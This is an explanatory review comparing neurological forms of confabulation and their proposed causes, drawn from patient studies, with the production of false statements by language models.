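# Clinical types of confabulation and kinds of fabrication in language models

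## What confabulation is, and how a language model comes to state falsehoods

Confabulation is the sincere telling of false memories, usually by people with amnesia after brain damage. Sergei Korsakoff described it in 1889, mostly in heavy drinkers with memory loss, and neurologists have since distinguished several forms. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce fluent but false statements. Neurologists have long disagreed about whether confabulation results from one fault or from several that produce similar errors, and the same question applies to language models.

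Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, describe a patient in Bern who acted on a false memory. The 58-year-old woman had severe amnesia after bleeding from an aneurysm, a ballooned stretch of artery, at the base of her brain. One morning she packed her suitcase and went to say goodbye to a nurse, explaining that she had to go home because nobody had fed her little boy. All her children were adults, and she regularly became upset when told this.

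In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

In everyday speech, the woman and the program both made something up. The little boy in her story had once existed, and she held to the story firmly enough to pack for it. The program's three dates have no visible source of this kind, and each new date replaced the last. These differences may be superficial, or they may point to different faults.

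AI researchers usually call such output "hallucination", but that word suggests false perception, so some writers borrowed "confabulation" from neurology as a closer fit. Some authors now use "confabulation" for any falsehood a model produces, and others only for errors that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. "Fabrication" is a more neutral name for false content that a model states as fact, and using it reserves "confabulation" for the clinical symptom.

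### Neither lying nor delusion

Moscovitch's 1995 book chapter *Confabulation* uses the phrase "honest lying" because the patient typically does not intend to deceive and does not know that the account is false. The chapter's main example is HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread damage to the frontal lobes. HW told an interviewer that he had been married for about four months, though his records showed that he had been married for more than 30 years. He then said that he had four children, the eldest aged 32, and laughed, "Not bad for 4 months!" Asked how this was possible, he explained that he and his wife had adopted them. HW agreed that this was very strange but still believed that he had been married for only four months.

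Moscovitch distinguishes primary from secondary confabulation in this exchange. HW's claim that he had been married for four months is primary, an honest answer to a plain question. His claim that the children were adopted is secondary, because he made it only when he had to reconcile his first answer with what he knew about his children. A theory that explains the adoption claim may therefore not explain the marriage claim.

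Mistaking confabulation for lying causes practical problems. The Psychiatric Times article *Confabulation* opens with the case of a 73-year-old stroke patient whose nursing-home aides thought his false stories about them were deliberate mischief.

Delusion is harder to distinguish from confabulation. According to Moscovitch, most confabulating patients are indifferent to their stories and may drop them as readily as keep them, whereas some psychiatric patients fiercely defend an elaborate system of beliefs. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, similarly argues that delusions necessarily resist counterevidence and typically clash with a person's other beliefs, while confabulations need not do either. But some confabulating patients do hold on to their stories despite counterevidence. Schnider (2003) quotes a man in a Bern hospital who conceded that the view from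 the window did not look like Bordeaux and added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" The medical reference work StatPearls leaves open whether the two conditions lie on one spectrum.

Even falsity is not a reliable sign of confabulation. A patient with no access to the facts of his own life might state his correct age by luck, and Bernecker argues that this would still be a confabulation. On his account, a confabulation lacks the right causal history because the seeming memory does not depend in the proper way on an earlier representation of the same thing. The qualification "proper" is important, because the woman with the suitcase was drawing on a real past. Still, the account shifts attention from whether a statement is true to how it was produced. The same shift is necessary with language models, which can also guess correctly.

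### The forms that clinicians describe

Berlyne (1972) complained in *Confabulation* that psychiatrists used the term widely but defined it poorly. Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues (2011), in *Confabulations (I)*, trace attempts to classify confabulations back to Karl Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 distinguished "momentary" ones from "fantastic" ones. Momentary confabulations seemed to cover an embarrassing lapse of memory, while fantastic ones went far beyond what covering a lapse would require.

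Berlyne kept both types but defined them more precisely. Momentary confabulations were brief, occurred only in reply to questions, and consisted of real memories moved to the wrong time. Fantastic confabulations were sustained, often grandiose, and needed no question. In 1987 Michael Kopelman classified confabulations by whether they were prompted, calling them "provoked" or "spontaneous". He observed that provoked errors resemble those of healthy people trying to recall something after a long delay, whereas the rarer spontaneous kind seemed to require both amnesia and frontal-lobe dysfunction. Other researchers countered that spontaneous confabulation was only a more severe form of provoked confabulation.

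Armin Schnider, the neurologist who led the Bern study, proposed four forms of confabulation in 2008. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) define them and look for each in 29 patients with amnesia.

| Form | What the clinician observes | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion in a memory test | False items in the recall of a word list or story | A woman recalls items that belong to a different test, sometimes from days before | Schnider and colleagues |
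| Momentary confabulation | A false memory told in answer to a question or in conversation | HW's marriage of four months | Moscovitch |
| Fantastic confabulation | A story that conflicts with common notions of reality | A man says that armed soldiers landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy | Nahum and colleagues |
| Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | False memories on which a disoriented patient acts | The woman who packed to go and feed her little boy | Schnider and colleagues |

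The categories overlap. Patients with the behaviourally spontaneous form also tell false memories in conversation, so Nahum and colleagues treat it as a special case of momentary confabulation in which patients act on their false memories and are disoriented. Some older terms in the patient studies are ambiguous too. "Provoked" can refer to a false word in a list-learning test, as Schnider's group used it in 1996, or to a whole invented story in reply to a question.

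In 2011, Lorente-Rovira and colleagues doubted that the evidence supported Schnider's subtypes, and noted that some patients fit neither category in the older two-way classifications. They thought it might be simpler and more useful to distinguish confabulations that occur in natural settings from those that appear only in neuropsychological tests.

### Three proposed mechanisms

A form of confabulation describes what the patient says, when they say it, and whether they act on it, but not what causes it. Most of the proposed causes are kinds of gap-filling, monitoring failure or memory misplacement.

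Gap-filling means producing an answer where no relevant memory exists. In the classical version, the motive is to avoid embarrassment. Schnider's group tested the idea with questions such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" No such princess exists, so any substantive answer must fill a gap. HW's claim that his children were adopted fits this account fairly well, but Moscovitch points out that his claim to have been married for four months does not, because a man married for 30 years has plenty to remember and HW volunteered the wrong figure with little prodding.

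Monitoring failure happens after something has come to mind. Moscovitch distinguishes two ways of remembering. In associative retrieval, a specific cue brings up a memory more or less automatically, as a face brings up a name. In strategic retrieval, which takes effort, a person works out where the answer might lie, finds a cue that triggers an association, and then checks whether the result answers the question and agrees with everything else they know. If it doesn't, they search again. On this theory, patients confabulate when they retrieve something faulty and state it without checking it properly. HW could notice a contradiction and even laugh at it, but he did not withdraw the answer.

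In memory misplacement, a person places real memories in the wrong setting. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a patient, C, who entered a London hospital in the early 2000s at the age of 61. C gave his age as 42 and the year as 1976. He said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, which had been true 30 years earlier, and had recently married a local girl in Lancaster, which had also once been true. Some of his other errors have a less clear origin. He believed his brother had moved abroad and that they had long been out of touch, when in fact his brother visited him every week.

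Schnider explains the behaviourally spontaneous form as a specific version of misplacement. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, argues that the healthy brain suppresses memories irrelevant to the present 200 to 300 milliseconds after they become active, before the person has recognised their content. Schnider calls this reality filtering and places it in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. When it fails, the person feels an old habit as a current duty. One patient, a retired psychiatrist, kept leaving her therapy sessions because she was convinced she had patients of her own to see.

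These mechanisms do not exclude one another. A single error can involve both misplacement, which describes what is wrong with the item, and monitoring failure, which describes how the wrong item got through. Reality filtering is also a check, though a fast and unconscious one, and Nahum and colleagues call it compatible with the main ideas of both the monitoring and the temporal theories. No form of confabulation is tied to one mechanism by definition. A false answer to a question could come from any of the three, and Nahum and colleagues conclude that momentary confabulations probably have diverse causes.

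### How two disorders can be told apart

To tell whether two problems are one disorder or separate ones, researchers usually look for a double dissociation, in which some patients have the first problem without the second and others have the second without the first. An example with four hypothetical patients shows why both groups are needed.

| Invented patient | False words when recalling a list | Acts on false memories |
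|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | No |
| Bruno | 30 | No |
| Clara | 28 | Yes |
| Anna | 1 | Yes |

Suppose a clinic has seen only David, Bruno and Clara. A single disorder that varies in severity could explain all three. David barely has it, Bruno has it badly enough to spoil his word recall, and in Clara it is so severe that it also governs her behaviour. Bruno shows that a patient can recall false words without acting on false memories, but this is only a single dissociation. Perhaps acting on a false memory takes more damage.

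Anna's case contradicts that explanation. If acting on false memories were the severe end of a single scale, she should also fail the word test, but she passes it. Anna and Bruno therefore do not fit on one scale of severity.

Both have real counterparts in the Bern study. The woman with the suitcase produced no false words in the list test. A 42-year-old woman who had been hit by a car produced 37, but she knew where she was, managed her daily life and never acted on a false belief.

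The inference has limits. Two patients can differ by chance or because a test is unreliable, and a dissociation shows that two problems can occur separately but not what causes either. The equivalent in language models would be two interventions, each of which affects one set of errors but not the other.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Failure by Interference* (2025) explains that the surrounding software then picks either the most likely token or one sampled at random in proportion to the probabilities. The software adds that token to the sequence, and the process repeats to produce longer text, such as a biography.

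During pretraining, the model learns "to guess the next word" across a very large body of text, in the words of the lecture slides *Introduction to Large Language Models*. After each guess, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computations, so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. Adjusting the weights to predict the end of "The capital of France is" strengthens the link between France and Paris, so the weights come to store facts as a by-product of prediction. Researchers call this store parametric knowledge. No one can look up a birthday in it as they could in a list, and no label marks which associations are reliable.

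Inside the model, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that changes as it passes through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for each layer, which in words is:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention, which consists of many small units called heads, moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, and much of what researchers call factual recall seems to happen there. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives a deliberately idealised example using the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". One attention head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the feed-forward part combines the two names and brings up the association with basketball. Another head carries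 that association to the last position, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for each possible token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If only three tokens were possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

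The probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 100 per cent, however little the model has learned about the subject, so the procedure always produces a token. It has no separate outcome for "nothing found". Like any other string of tokens, "I don't know" appears only if training has made it likely enough in that context.

Sampling offers a simple explanation of why the model gave three different birthdays for Kalai. If the model spreads its probability thinly over many dates, repeated draws will produce different ones. If the software always chose the likeliest token, it would tend to give the same date every time, which would look like a settled belief even though the probabilities were spread just as thinly. Part of the apparent contrast between a model whose answers vary and a patient who keeps to one answer may therefore come from a software setting.

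Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good replies and then reinforcing the kinds of reply that people or other AI systems rate highly. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that such methods reduce some falsehoods, but they argue that the usual tests encourage falsehoods, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune a model to score well are tuning it to guess.

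Each of the three mechanisms proposed for patients has a possible counterpart in a language model. The training text may never have contained Kalai's birthday, so any date the model gives fills a gap. Or the weights may hold a namesake's birthday, which the model attributes to Kalai. In either case, the hidden states might carry some sign that the date is doubtful, and the model might output it anyway, which would resemble a failure of monitoring. The user sees the same answer, "15-06", in every case, so the answer alone doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

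## Studies of patients: do the forms of confabulation have different causes?

To find out what causes a patient's false answers, neurologists and psychologists have looked for tasks that only people with one of the proposed faults should fail. A patient who fills gaps in memory should answer questions that have no answer. One who misplaces memories in time should confuse pictures seen an hour ago with pictures seen a minute ago, and one who does not check what they recall should accept stories that contradict common knowledge.

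### Questions about things that do not exist

In 1996 Schnider and colleagues tested 16 people with severe amnesia, six of whom had acted on a false memory at least once. Their questionnaire on gap-filling had 30 questions, half about real people, places and rare words and half about invented ones, such as Princess Lolita, a place called Premont and a thing called a water-cove. The examiner asked patients to answer as well as they could.

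Mercer and colleagues had tried something similar in 1977. They asked patients very hard questions, and when a patient said "I don't know", they pretended in a later session that the patient had given an answer which the examiner had forgotten to write down. This method pressed patients to invent answers, and it assumed that they really did not know the correct ones. Questions about made-up things avoid both problems, and AI researchers have since asked language models similar questions.

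On average, healthy volunteers answered 0.8 of the 15 invented questions, compared with 1.1 for amnesic patients who had never acted on a false memory and 3.2 for those who had. Schnider and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups and concluded that confabulation does not generally come from an indiscriminate urge to fill gaps.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. Only five of the six patients who acted on false memories took the questionnaire, and with so few people a statistical test can miss even a large difference. The published figures fit only one set of scores for the five: 0, 0, 1, 7 and 8. No healthy volunteer answered more than three of the invented questions. Two patients answered about half of them and two answered none, so the average of 3.2 is not typical of any of the five. It is safer to conclude that a person can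 act on false memories without any tendency to fill gaps, since at least two of the five did.

The gap-filling theory also assumes that patients have gaps in their memory. The Bern group checked this with recognition tests, showing patients a long series of pictures or nonsense words and asking which ones they had already seen. About 20 other items came between repeats, too many for patients to rely on short-term memory. Several patients, including some who acted on false memories, scored in the normal range, so they had stored the material and could recognise it. However, none of the 16 patients could recall more than four words of a list after a delay.

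Unexpectedly, patients who produced more intrusions (false words in the list test) also recalled more correct words after a delay (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match) and did better at producing words quickly. Schnider and colleagues suggest that intrusions are a side effect of effort, because a patient who searches a damaged memory widely retrieves more words, both right and wrong. This pattern can hold only among people with amnesia, since healthy people recall the most words and produce almost no false ones.

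### The same pictures an hour later

If the patients who acted on false memories had enough memories, perhaps they could not tell which ones belonged to the present. To test this idea, patients do the picture task twice. In the first run, the patient sees 120 pictures, some of them more than once, and says "yes" to any picture that has already appeared. Familiarity is enough to answer correctly. About an hour later, the patient sees the same pictures in a different order and must say "yes" only to those that have already appeared in the second run. Every picture looks familiar by then, so the patient can no longer rely on familiarity.

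The score, called temporal context confusion or TCC, measures how far false alarms increase between the runs:

TCC = FP2/Hits2 − FP1/Hits1

Hits are correct "yes" answers, and false positives (FP) are "yes" answers to pictures that have not yet appeared in that run. Each run has 40 possible hits and 80 possible false positives. The numbers 1 and 2 stand for the run. Two of the invented patients from the earlier example can show how the score works: Clara, who acts on false memories, and Bruno, who does not.

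| Invented patient | Run 1: FP/Hits | Run 2: FP/Hits | TCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 4/36 = 0.11 | 19/30 = 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Bruno | 8/32 = 0.25 | 13/30 = 0.43 | 0.18 |

Bruno makes twice as many false alarms as Clara in the first run, perhaps because his memory is worse or because he tends to say "yes" when unsure. Subtracting the first run removes most of the effect of either. The two final scores match the mean TCCs that Nahum and colleagues found in real patients, which were 0.52 in those who acted on false memories and 0.18 in other amnesic patients. Schnider's group uses a cutoff of 0.3.

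In the Bern study, five of the six patients who acted on false memories took both runs, and each scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy volunteer. The other amnesic patients did about as well as the healthy volunteers, so severe memory loss alone did not raise the score. The three patients the staff judged worst affected, including the woman with the suitcase, had the highest scores. Groups of patients rarely separate this cleanly, but this result comes from only five people.

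Because the score divides false alarms by recognised repeats, a high score can reflect missed repeats as well as confusion between the runs. If Bruno tired in the second run and recognised only 15 repeats, still with 13 false alarms, his TCC would rise to 0.62 even though he had confused no more pictures than before.

Schnider supports the idea of a reality filter with other kinds of evidence. When healthy people do the second run, they activate the same part of the orbitofrontal cortex that is most often damaged in these patients. In scalp recordings, pictures appearing for the first time within the second run, the ones on which patients fail, evoke a different response from all the others after 200 to 300 milliseconds. Responses that distinguish new pictures from repeats in the first run come later, at 400 to 600 milliseconds. As individual patients regained the ability to disregard the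 first run, they also stopped acting on false memories and were no longer disoriented. These improvements could occur together without one causing the other, and a treatment trial could test whether one does.

Schnider traces the filter to a much older ability called extinction, which is learning that an expected event no longer happens. The retired psychiatrist who kept leaving her therapy sessions never found any patients waiting for her, yet she went on believing they were there. To test extinction, the researchers repeatedly showed patients the same two faces and asked them to predict which one would have a black disk on its nose. After several correct choices the disk did not appear, a sign that it had moved to the other face. In the 2012 study, patients who acted on false memories chose the old face again after 74 per cent of these missing disks, compared with 24 per cent for other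 amnesic patients. The task involves no personal memories and hardly any passage of time, so confusion about dates cannot easily explain poor performance on it.

### Four forms in 29 patients

The 1996 study had compared only false words in a list test with actions based on false memories. Nahum and colleagues compared all four of Schnider's forms in 29 amnesic patients in Geneva. They counted false words in a list test and, for momentary confabulation, false answers to a questionnaire about the patient's own life, the present time and place, and general knowledge. Hospital staff observed which patients acted on false memories. Five patients repeatedly tried to leave for work, and one man believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both regularly visited him.

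| Form | Patients who showed it | What went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion in a memory test | 9 of 27 tested | None of the abilities measured |
| Momentary confabulation | 19 of 19 tested | Slow switching between tasks, answers to invented questions, high TCC |
| Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | 10 of 29 | Failed extinction, high TCC, very poor delayed recall |
| Fantastic confabulation | 1 of 29 | Failure on most tests |

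Intrusions were unrelated to acting on false memories. One man produced 20 false words but never acted on a false belief, while two patients who did act on false memories produced one false word or none. This repeated the double dissociation found in 1996 in new patients. The link between false words and better recall did not reappear.

Nahum and colleagues also report a double dissociation between intrusions and momentary confabulations, but the evidence for it is weaker. The man with 20 false words has no questionnaire score. The clearest contrast is between the man with the fantastic stories, who gave 21 false answers and one false word, and a 19-year-old with a head injury, who gave one false answer and seven false words.

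No single fault accounted for momentary confabulation. The best predictor was trail making, a pencil-and-paper test in which the patient first joins numbers in order, then alternates between numbers and letters. The extra time the second part takes, which indicates how easily someone switches between tasks, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in false answers. Researchers call such control of one's own thinking executive function. An older theory holds that confabulation arises when amnesia combines with damage to executive function.

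Patients who answered more of the invented questions also tended to give more false answers on the main questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69. Nahum and colleagues took this as some support for the old gap-filling idea, at least for some momentary confabulations. The support is thin, because only five of the 25 patients who heard the invented questions answered any of them, and the man with the fantastic stories scored highest on both these questions and false answers on the main questionnaire. Leaving him out of the published table lowers the correlation to about 0.30, which could easily be chance with 14 patients. He may also have influenced the trail-making result, since the second part took him 320 seconds longer than the first.

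A high TCC was the remaining correlate of momentary confabulation, but only for questions about the patient's own life and present situation. Patients who acted on false memories gave about 10 false answers on average, compared with about 5 for the others. The difference was no longer significant when questions about time and place were excluded. Much of the overlap between the two forms therefore came from disorientation, which is part of the definition of the behaviourally spontaneous form.

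The tests of reality filtering best identified the patients who acted on false memories. Extinction errors and delayed recall together correctly classified all ten of these patients and 89 per cent of the others. TCC did not improve the classification once extinction errors were included, as one would expect if both tasks measure the same process. Poor task-switching did not improve it either. Two patients also showed one form of confabulation with little or none of the other. A 49-year-old man acted on false memories but gave only one false answer to the questionnaire, and a 52-year-old man gave seven but never acted on them.

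The evidence on fantastic confabulation comes from one patient, whose case does little to establish it as a separate disorder. The 34-year-old who told of soldiers landing in his garden had suffered widespread brain damage when his heart stopped. He failed the tests of reality filtering about as badly as the patients who acted on false memories, and also failed most tests of memory and executive function. He spent much of the day in bed and sometimes tried to leave the unit without explaining why, so the researchers could not be sure whether he was acting on his stories. They suggest that this form reflects several severe failures at once, which is a reasonable guess.

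These results count against the view that confabulation is one disorder that varies only in severity, but they do not identify a single cause for each form. Acting on false memories has a strong candidate cause, momentary confabulation has several partial ones, and intrusions have none that held up in both studies.

### Fairy tales and implausible events

Schnider's account of why patients act on false memories faced its most serious challenge from Gilboa, Alain and colleagues (2006), in *Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations*. The team included Moscovitch and tested his theory of strategic retrieval against Schnider's account. Like Schnider, they identified confabulating patients by their inappropriate actions, so both sides were trying to explain the same behaviour.

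Their first experiment used Schnider's picture task. Six of eight comparison patients also had high TCC scores, although none of the eight confabulated. If confusing the two runs were enough to cause confabulation, those six should have confabulated.

In the second experiment, patients retold fairy tales and Bible stories. Only the confabulating patients merged details from different stories, an error like having Cinderella prick her finger on a spindle. A poor search followed by a poor check explains this more readily than a failure to separate past from present, because a fairy tale has no date in the listener's life. The search brings up a detail from the wrong tale, and the patient does not notice that it doesn't belong. Moscovitch and Melo had found something similar in 1997, when they gave patients cue words and asked for related events. Their confabulating patients supplied more wrong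 details about both public history and their own lives.

In the third experiment, which tested recognition, only the confabulating patients endorsed implausible events. Recognition tasks need little searching of memory because the examiner supplies the event. Errors on them therefore suggest a failure at the checking stage, where a person would normally notice that an event cannot have happened.

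Schnider's group has replied to parts of this. To explain the high scores in patients who did not confabulate, Nahum and colleagues point to the severity of amnesia. The Bern and Geneva studies admitted only patients with very poor recall, and even among them, delayed recall helped to separate those who acted on false memories from those who did not. TCC may therefore be a reliable guide only when patients have equally bad memories. On this account, a person would need both a faulty filter and severe amnesia to confabulate in this way.

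The evidence from fairy tales is harder to dismiss. In the Geneva study, patients who acted on false memories made few errors of general knowledge, averaging 1.3 against 0.5 for the others, which was not a significant difference. Nahum and colleagues add that even people with extremely severe confusion about reality may make no such errors. If a general failure to search and check memory caused the disorder, general knowledge should suffer too. But the Geneva questionnaire may have been too easy to expose this failure, because a short factual question calls for one item, while retelling a story calls for many in the right order, and each step can go wrong.

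Gilboa's group had used a task in which some new pictures resembled earlier ones, to see whether patients also confused the content of memories. In a further reply, Schnider reports that when healthy people recognise such a lookalike, their brains respond at the same time as in reality filtering, at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but with the opposite electrical sign. He concludes that checking what a memory contains and sensing whether it concerns the present are separate processes. The recordings support this for healthy brains, but Schnider calls his account of how the sequence breaks down in patients a hypothesis.

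One monitoring theory with less support than some others is that patients lose track of where a memory came from, such as whether they lived through an event or only heard about it. In 1997, Johnson, O'Connor and Cantor found no difference on tests of this ability between a confabulating patient and non-confabulating patients.

The evidence on executive function is also divided. Studies of mixed groups of brain-damaged patients often link poor executive function to false answers, but among patients with equally severe amnesia, those who act on false memories have not usually had worse executive function than the others. *Relationships Between Confabulations and Mental Time Travel in Alzheimer's Disease* describes the same conflict among amnesic patients and cites studies of Alzheimer's disease that found no relationship between executive function and confabulation.

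### Habits taken for single events

Gianfranco Dalla Barba, who devised the questionnaire that the Geneva group used, explains confabulation as a disorder of personal time. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, distinguish two kinds of awareness: knowing a fact, such as who is president, and placing an event in one's own past, present or future. They call the second kind temporal consciousness and propose that it still operates in confabulating patients but goes wrong.

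CA, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, illustrates the typical result. When a doctor asked how her illness had begun, she said that her throat had been so sore that she couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. Her account sounds odd only to a listener who knows her age. Another patient, MG, told the radiologist while waiting for a brain scan that he had accompanied a friend to the neurology department that day. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

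According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, in most confabulations the patient mistakes something that used to happen often, or something learned thoroughly, for a single event. Bizarre stories made up less than 5 per cent of the confabulations in the studies they review. The same patients make similar mistakes about their present surroundings and about tomorrow. One man, MB, tried to leave his hospital room because he thought a taxi was waiting to take him to buy clothes. In tests, 20 patients with different diseases and lesions made errors about the past, present and future, which is the best evidence that the disorder extends beyond memory of the past.

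Schnider's patients also act out old habits, and his theory and Dalla Barba and La Corte's are both versions of memory misplacement, but they differ over what fails. Schnider thinks it is the reality filter. Dalla Barba and La Corte think that the hippocampus, the part of the brain most closely associated with forming new memories, supports temporal consciousness, and that confabulation arises when the hippocampus still works but the regions it works with are damaged or disconnected. Destroying the hippocampus on both sides should then abolish personal time, leaving a patient amnesic but free of confabulation. In support, Dalla Barba and La Corte cite a review of 79 cases of confabulation, none with hippocampal lesions, and 28 further patients whose hippocampi were normal.

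They call this pattern "uncontroversial", but Schnider had disputed it two years earlier. He wrote that patients who confuse reality often have no hippocampal damage, but that the damage "may also be maximal". One of the cases he cited was a young lawyer with encephalitis who searched desperately for her files because she thought a court was expecting her. A single well-documented patient with no working hippocampus who acted on false memories would refute the strict version of Dalla Barba's claim. The large number of patients with a spared hippocampus may mean only that people need some stored memories before they can misplace them.

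Nahum and colleagues raise a different objection, that supporters of temporal theories have not proposed specific experiments to test them. If TCC counts as such a test, their own data give the temporal view some support, but only for disoriented patients who also act on false memories. The habit account has a practical advantage over both filter and search theories because it predicts what patients will say. It is less helpful in explaining why some patients act on their confabulations while others only talk about them.

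### Stories that flatter

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues observed that patients' false memories tended to be more pleasant than the truth, and proposed that patients' wish to see themselves in a better light shapes what they recall when their memory is damaged. Unlike the old idea that patients confabulate to cover up embarrassment, this explanation does not require them to notice a gap in their memory, because the motive affects which memories come to mind. *Confabulations (II)*, a review of explanatory models, treats the early gap-filling theories as outdated but notes that motivational theories have begun to regain popularity.

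Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether reality filtering works less well for pleasant material. Nineteen healthy people did the two-run picture task with 240 photographs, half neutral and half pleasant, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. They were slightly slower and less accurate with pleasant pictures in both runs. The brain response that marks reality filtering was equally strong for pleasant and neutral pictures.

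This result counts against the specific proposal that positive emotion weakens the filter. It has little bearing on Fotopoulou's broader claim, because looking at an attractive landscape gives healthy volunteers no motive to misremember their own lives. Patients provide better counterevidence to that claim. Liverani and colleagues point out that people who act on false memories mostly attend to business meetings and family duties, which are not obviously pleasant. The man in Geneva who thought he had to bury his wife and daughter had nothing to gain from the belief. Korsakoff also recorded confabulations with dark content.

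A motive might still influence which false memories a patient tells without explaining why the patient tells any. The woman in Bern believed that her grown-up son was still small and hungry. Attachment to her children may explain the subject of that belief, but many people with strong attachments and poor memories do not confabulate.

### Where the damage lies

If the forms of confabulation have different causes, each might be linked to damage in a different part of the brain. Schnider argues that this is true of the behaviourally spontaneous form. He wrote in 2013 that, excluding dementia and acute confusion, every patient so far described with a circumscribed lesion had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex or to a region directly connected with it. Dalla Barba and La Corte count lesions in more than 20 brain areas across all kinds of confabulation and mention spontaneous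 cases in which the orbitofrontal cortex and related structures were intact. Part of this disagreement comes from definitions, since a confabulation can be called "spontaneous" even if the patient doesn't act on it. Schnider's phrase "directly connected" could also cover many regions. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* concludes that damage to a single area can rarely explain confabulation in dementia, where damage is diffuse.

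Lesion network mapping seemed to explain how damage in scattered places could produce one symptom. Researchers use brain scans of healthy people to find which regions are normally active in step with the site of each patient's lesion, then compare the resulting networks across patients. *Network Localization of Spontaneous Confabulation* (2024) applied this method to 25 lesions from published cases, using scans of 1,000 people. The lesions were in many places, but all 25 had connections to the mammillary bodies, two small structures deep in the brain that Korsakoff's syndrome typically damages. Lesions that cause confabulation also had stronger connections to the orbitofrontal cortex than lesions that cause amnesia did. These results fit Schnider's anatomy fairly well.

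In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues argued in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that the method tends to produce nearly the same map for any condition. They got essentially the same map from hypothetical lesions scattered at random. As The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* explains, every patient's network comes from the same scans of healthy people, so combining many networks increasingly reproduces the healthy brain's general wiring and obscures what is specific to the disorder.

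Aaron Boes, who helped to develop the method, replied that researchers can deal with the problem by comparing patients with a well-matched group whose lesions cause something else. The confabulation study compared its lesions with those linked to delusions, amnesia and a mixture of other symptoms. Its finding that lesions causing confabulation had stronger orbitofrontal connections than those causing amnesia is therefore more informative than the figure of 25 out of 25. Researchers still disagree about whether comparison groups are enough to solve the problem. Luca Cocchi, one of the critics, told The Transmitter that the method probably cannot be fixed, while Cui, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* that a corrected version does find networks specific to particular symptoms.

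Even a reliable map would not show which theory is right, because all of them could fit a network that joins the orbitofrontal cortex to the brain's memory structures. Moscovitch's checking process also depends on the frontal lobes, and Dalla Barba's theory allows for damage to anything that works with the hippocampus.

### Agreement and disagreement

The rival groups agree on more than their exchanges suggest. None thinks patients invent stories mainly to hide an embarrassing gap in memory, although Nahum and colleagues allow for some automatic gap-filling. All hold that many confabulations contain real memories, such as old habits, items from another test or details from another story. They also accept that amnesia alone is not enough to cause confabulation, because many people with severe amnesia do not act on false memories or tell elaborate ones.

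The two theories differ on what must be added to amnesia to produce confabulation. Failure of Schnider's filter is most closely associated with acting on false memories and has a plausible biological basis, but Gilboa's group showed that people can fail the filter's main test without confabulating. Strategic retrieval explains errors about fairy tales and public history, which the filter does not readily explain, yet some patients who are deeply confused about their own lives answer general knowledge questions correctly. Both theories could be true of the same patient, with an early filter and a later check failing to different degrees. No study has yet measured both in a group large enough to test this.

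In the only study that compared all four forms of confabulation, the evidence on fantastic confabulation comes from a single case. Momentary confabulation seems to be a collection of errors with several causes. The best-supported distinction is between producing false words in a list test and acting on false memories. Studies in 1996 and 2012 both found double dissociations between the two, but Schnider's group carried out both studies and also proposed the categories, so confirmation from another laboratory would be useful. This distinction is close to the simpler one that Lorente-Rovira and colleagues preferred, between everyday confabulations and those seen only in tests.

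## Theory: arguments for one cause of fabrication and for several

Neurologists learned about confabulation by comparing patients with different kinds of brain damage. Nobody can repeat those studies on a language model, but researchers can still use the theories behind them to design tests, as long as patients and models are alike in the ways that matter for each test.

### How far the analogy goes

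In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) made an early case that the clinical term "confabulation" describes a chatbot's errors better than "hallucination". They added that they did not mean to present models as human.

Smith and colleagues also extend the comparison to anatomy. They say that confabulation often accompanies damage to the right half of the brain, which leaves a literal-minded and overconfident left half in control, and that current models resemble that left half. In this comparison, a person who reviews the model's output plays the role of the missing right half. They offer this only as a metaphor, but it fits poorly with the patient studies, which point to the orbitofrontal cortex and its links with memory structures. Their advice that people should check model output in medicine does not depend on the anatomy.

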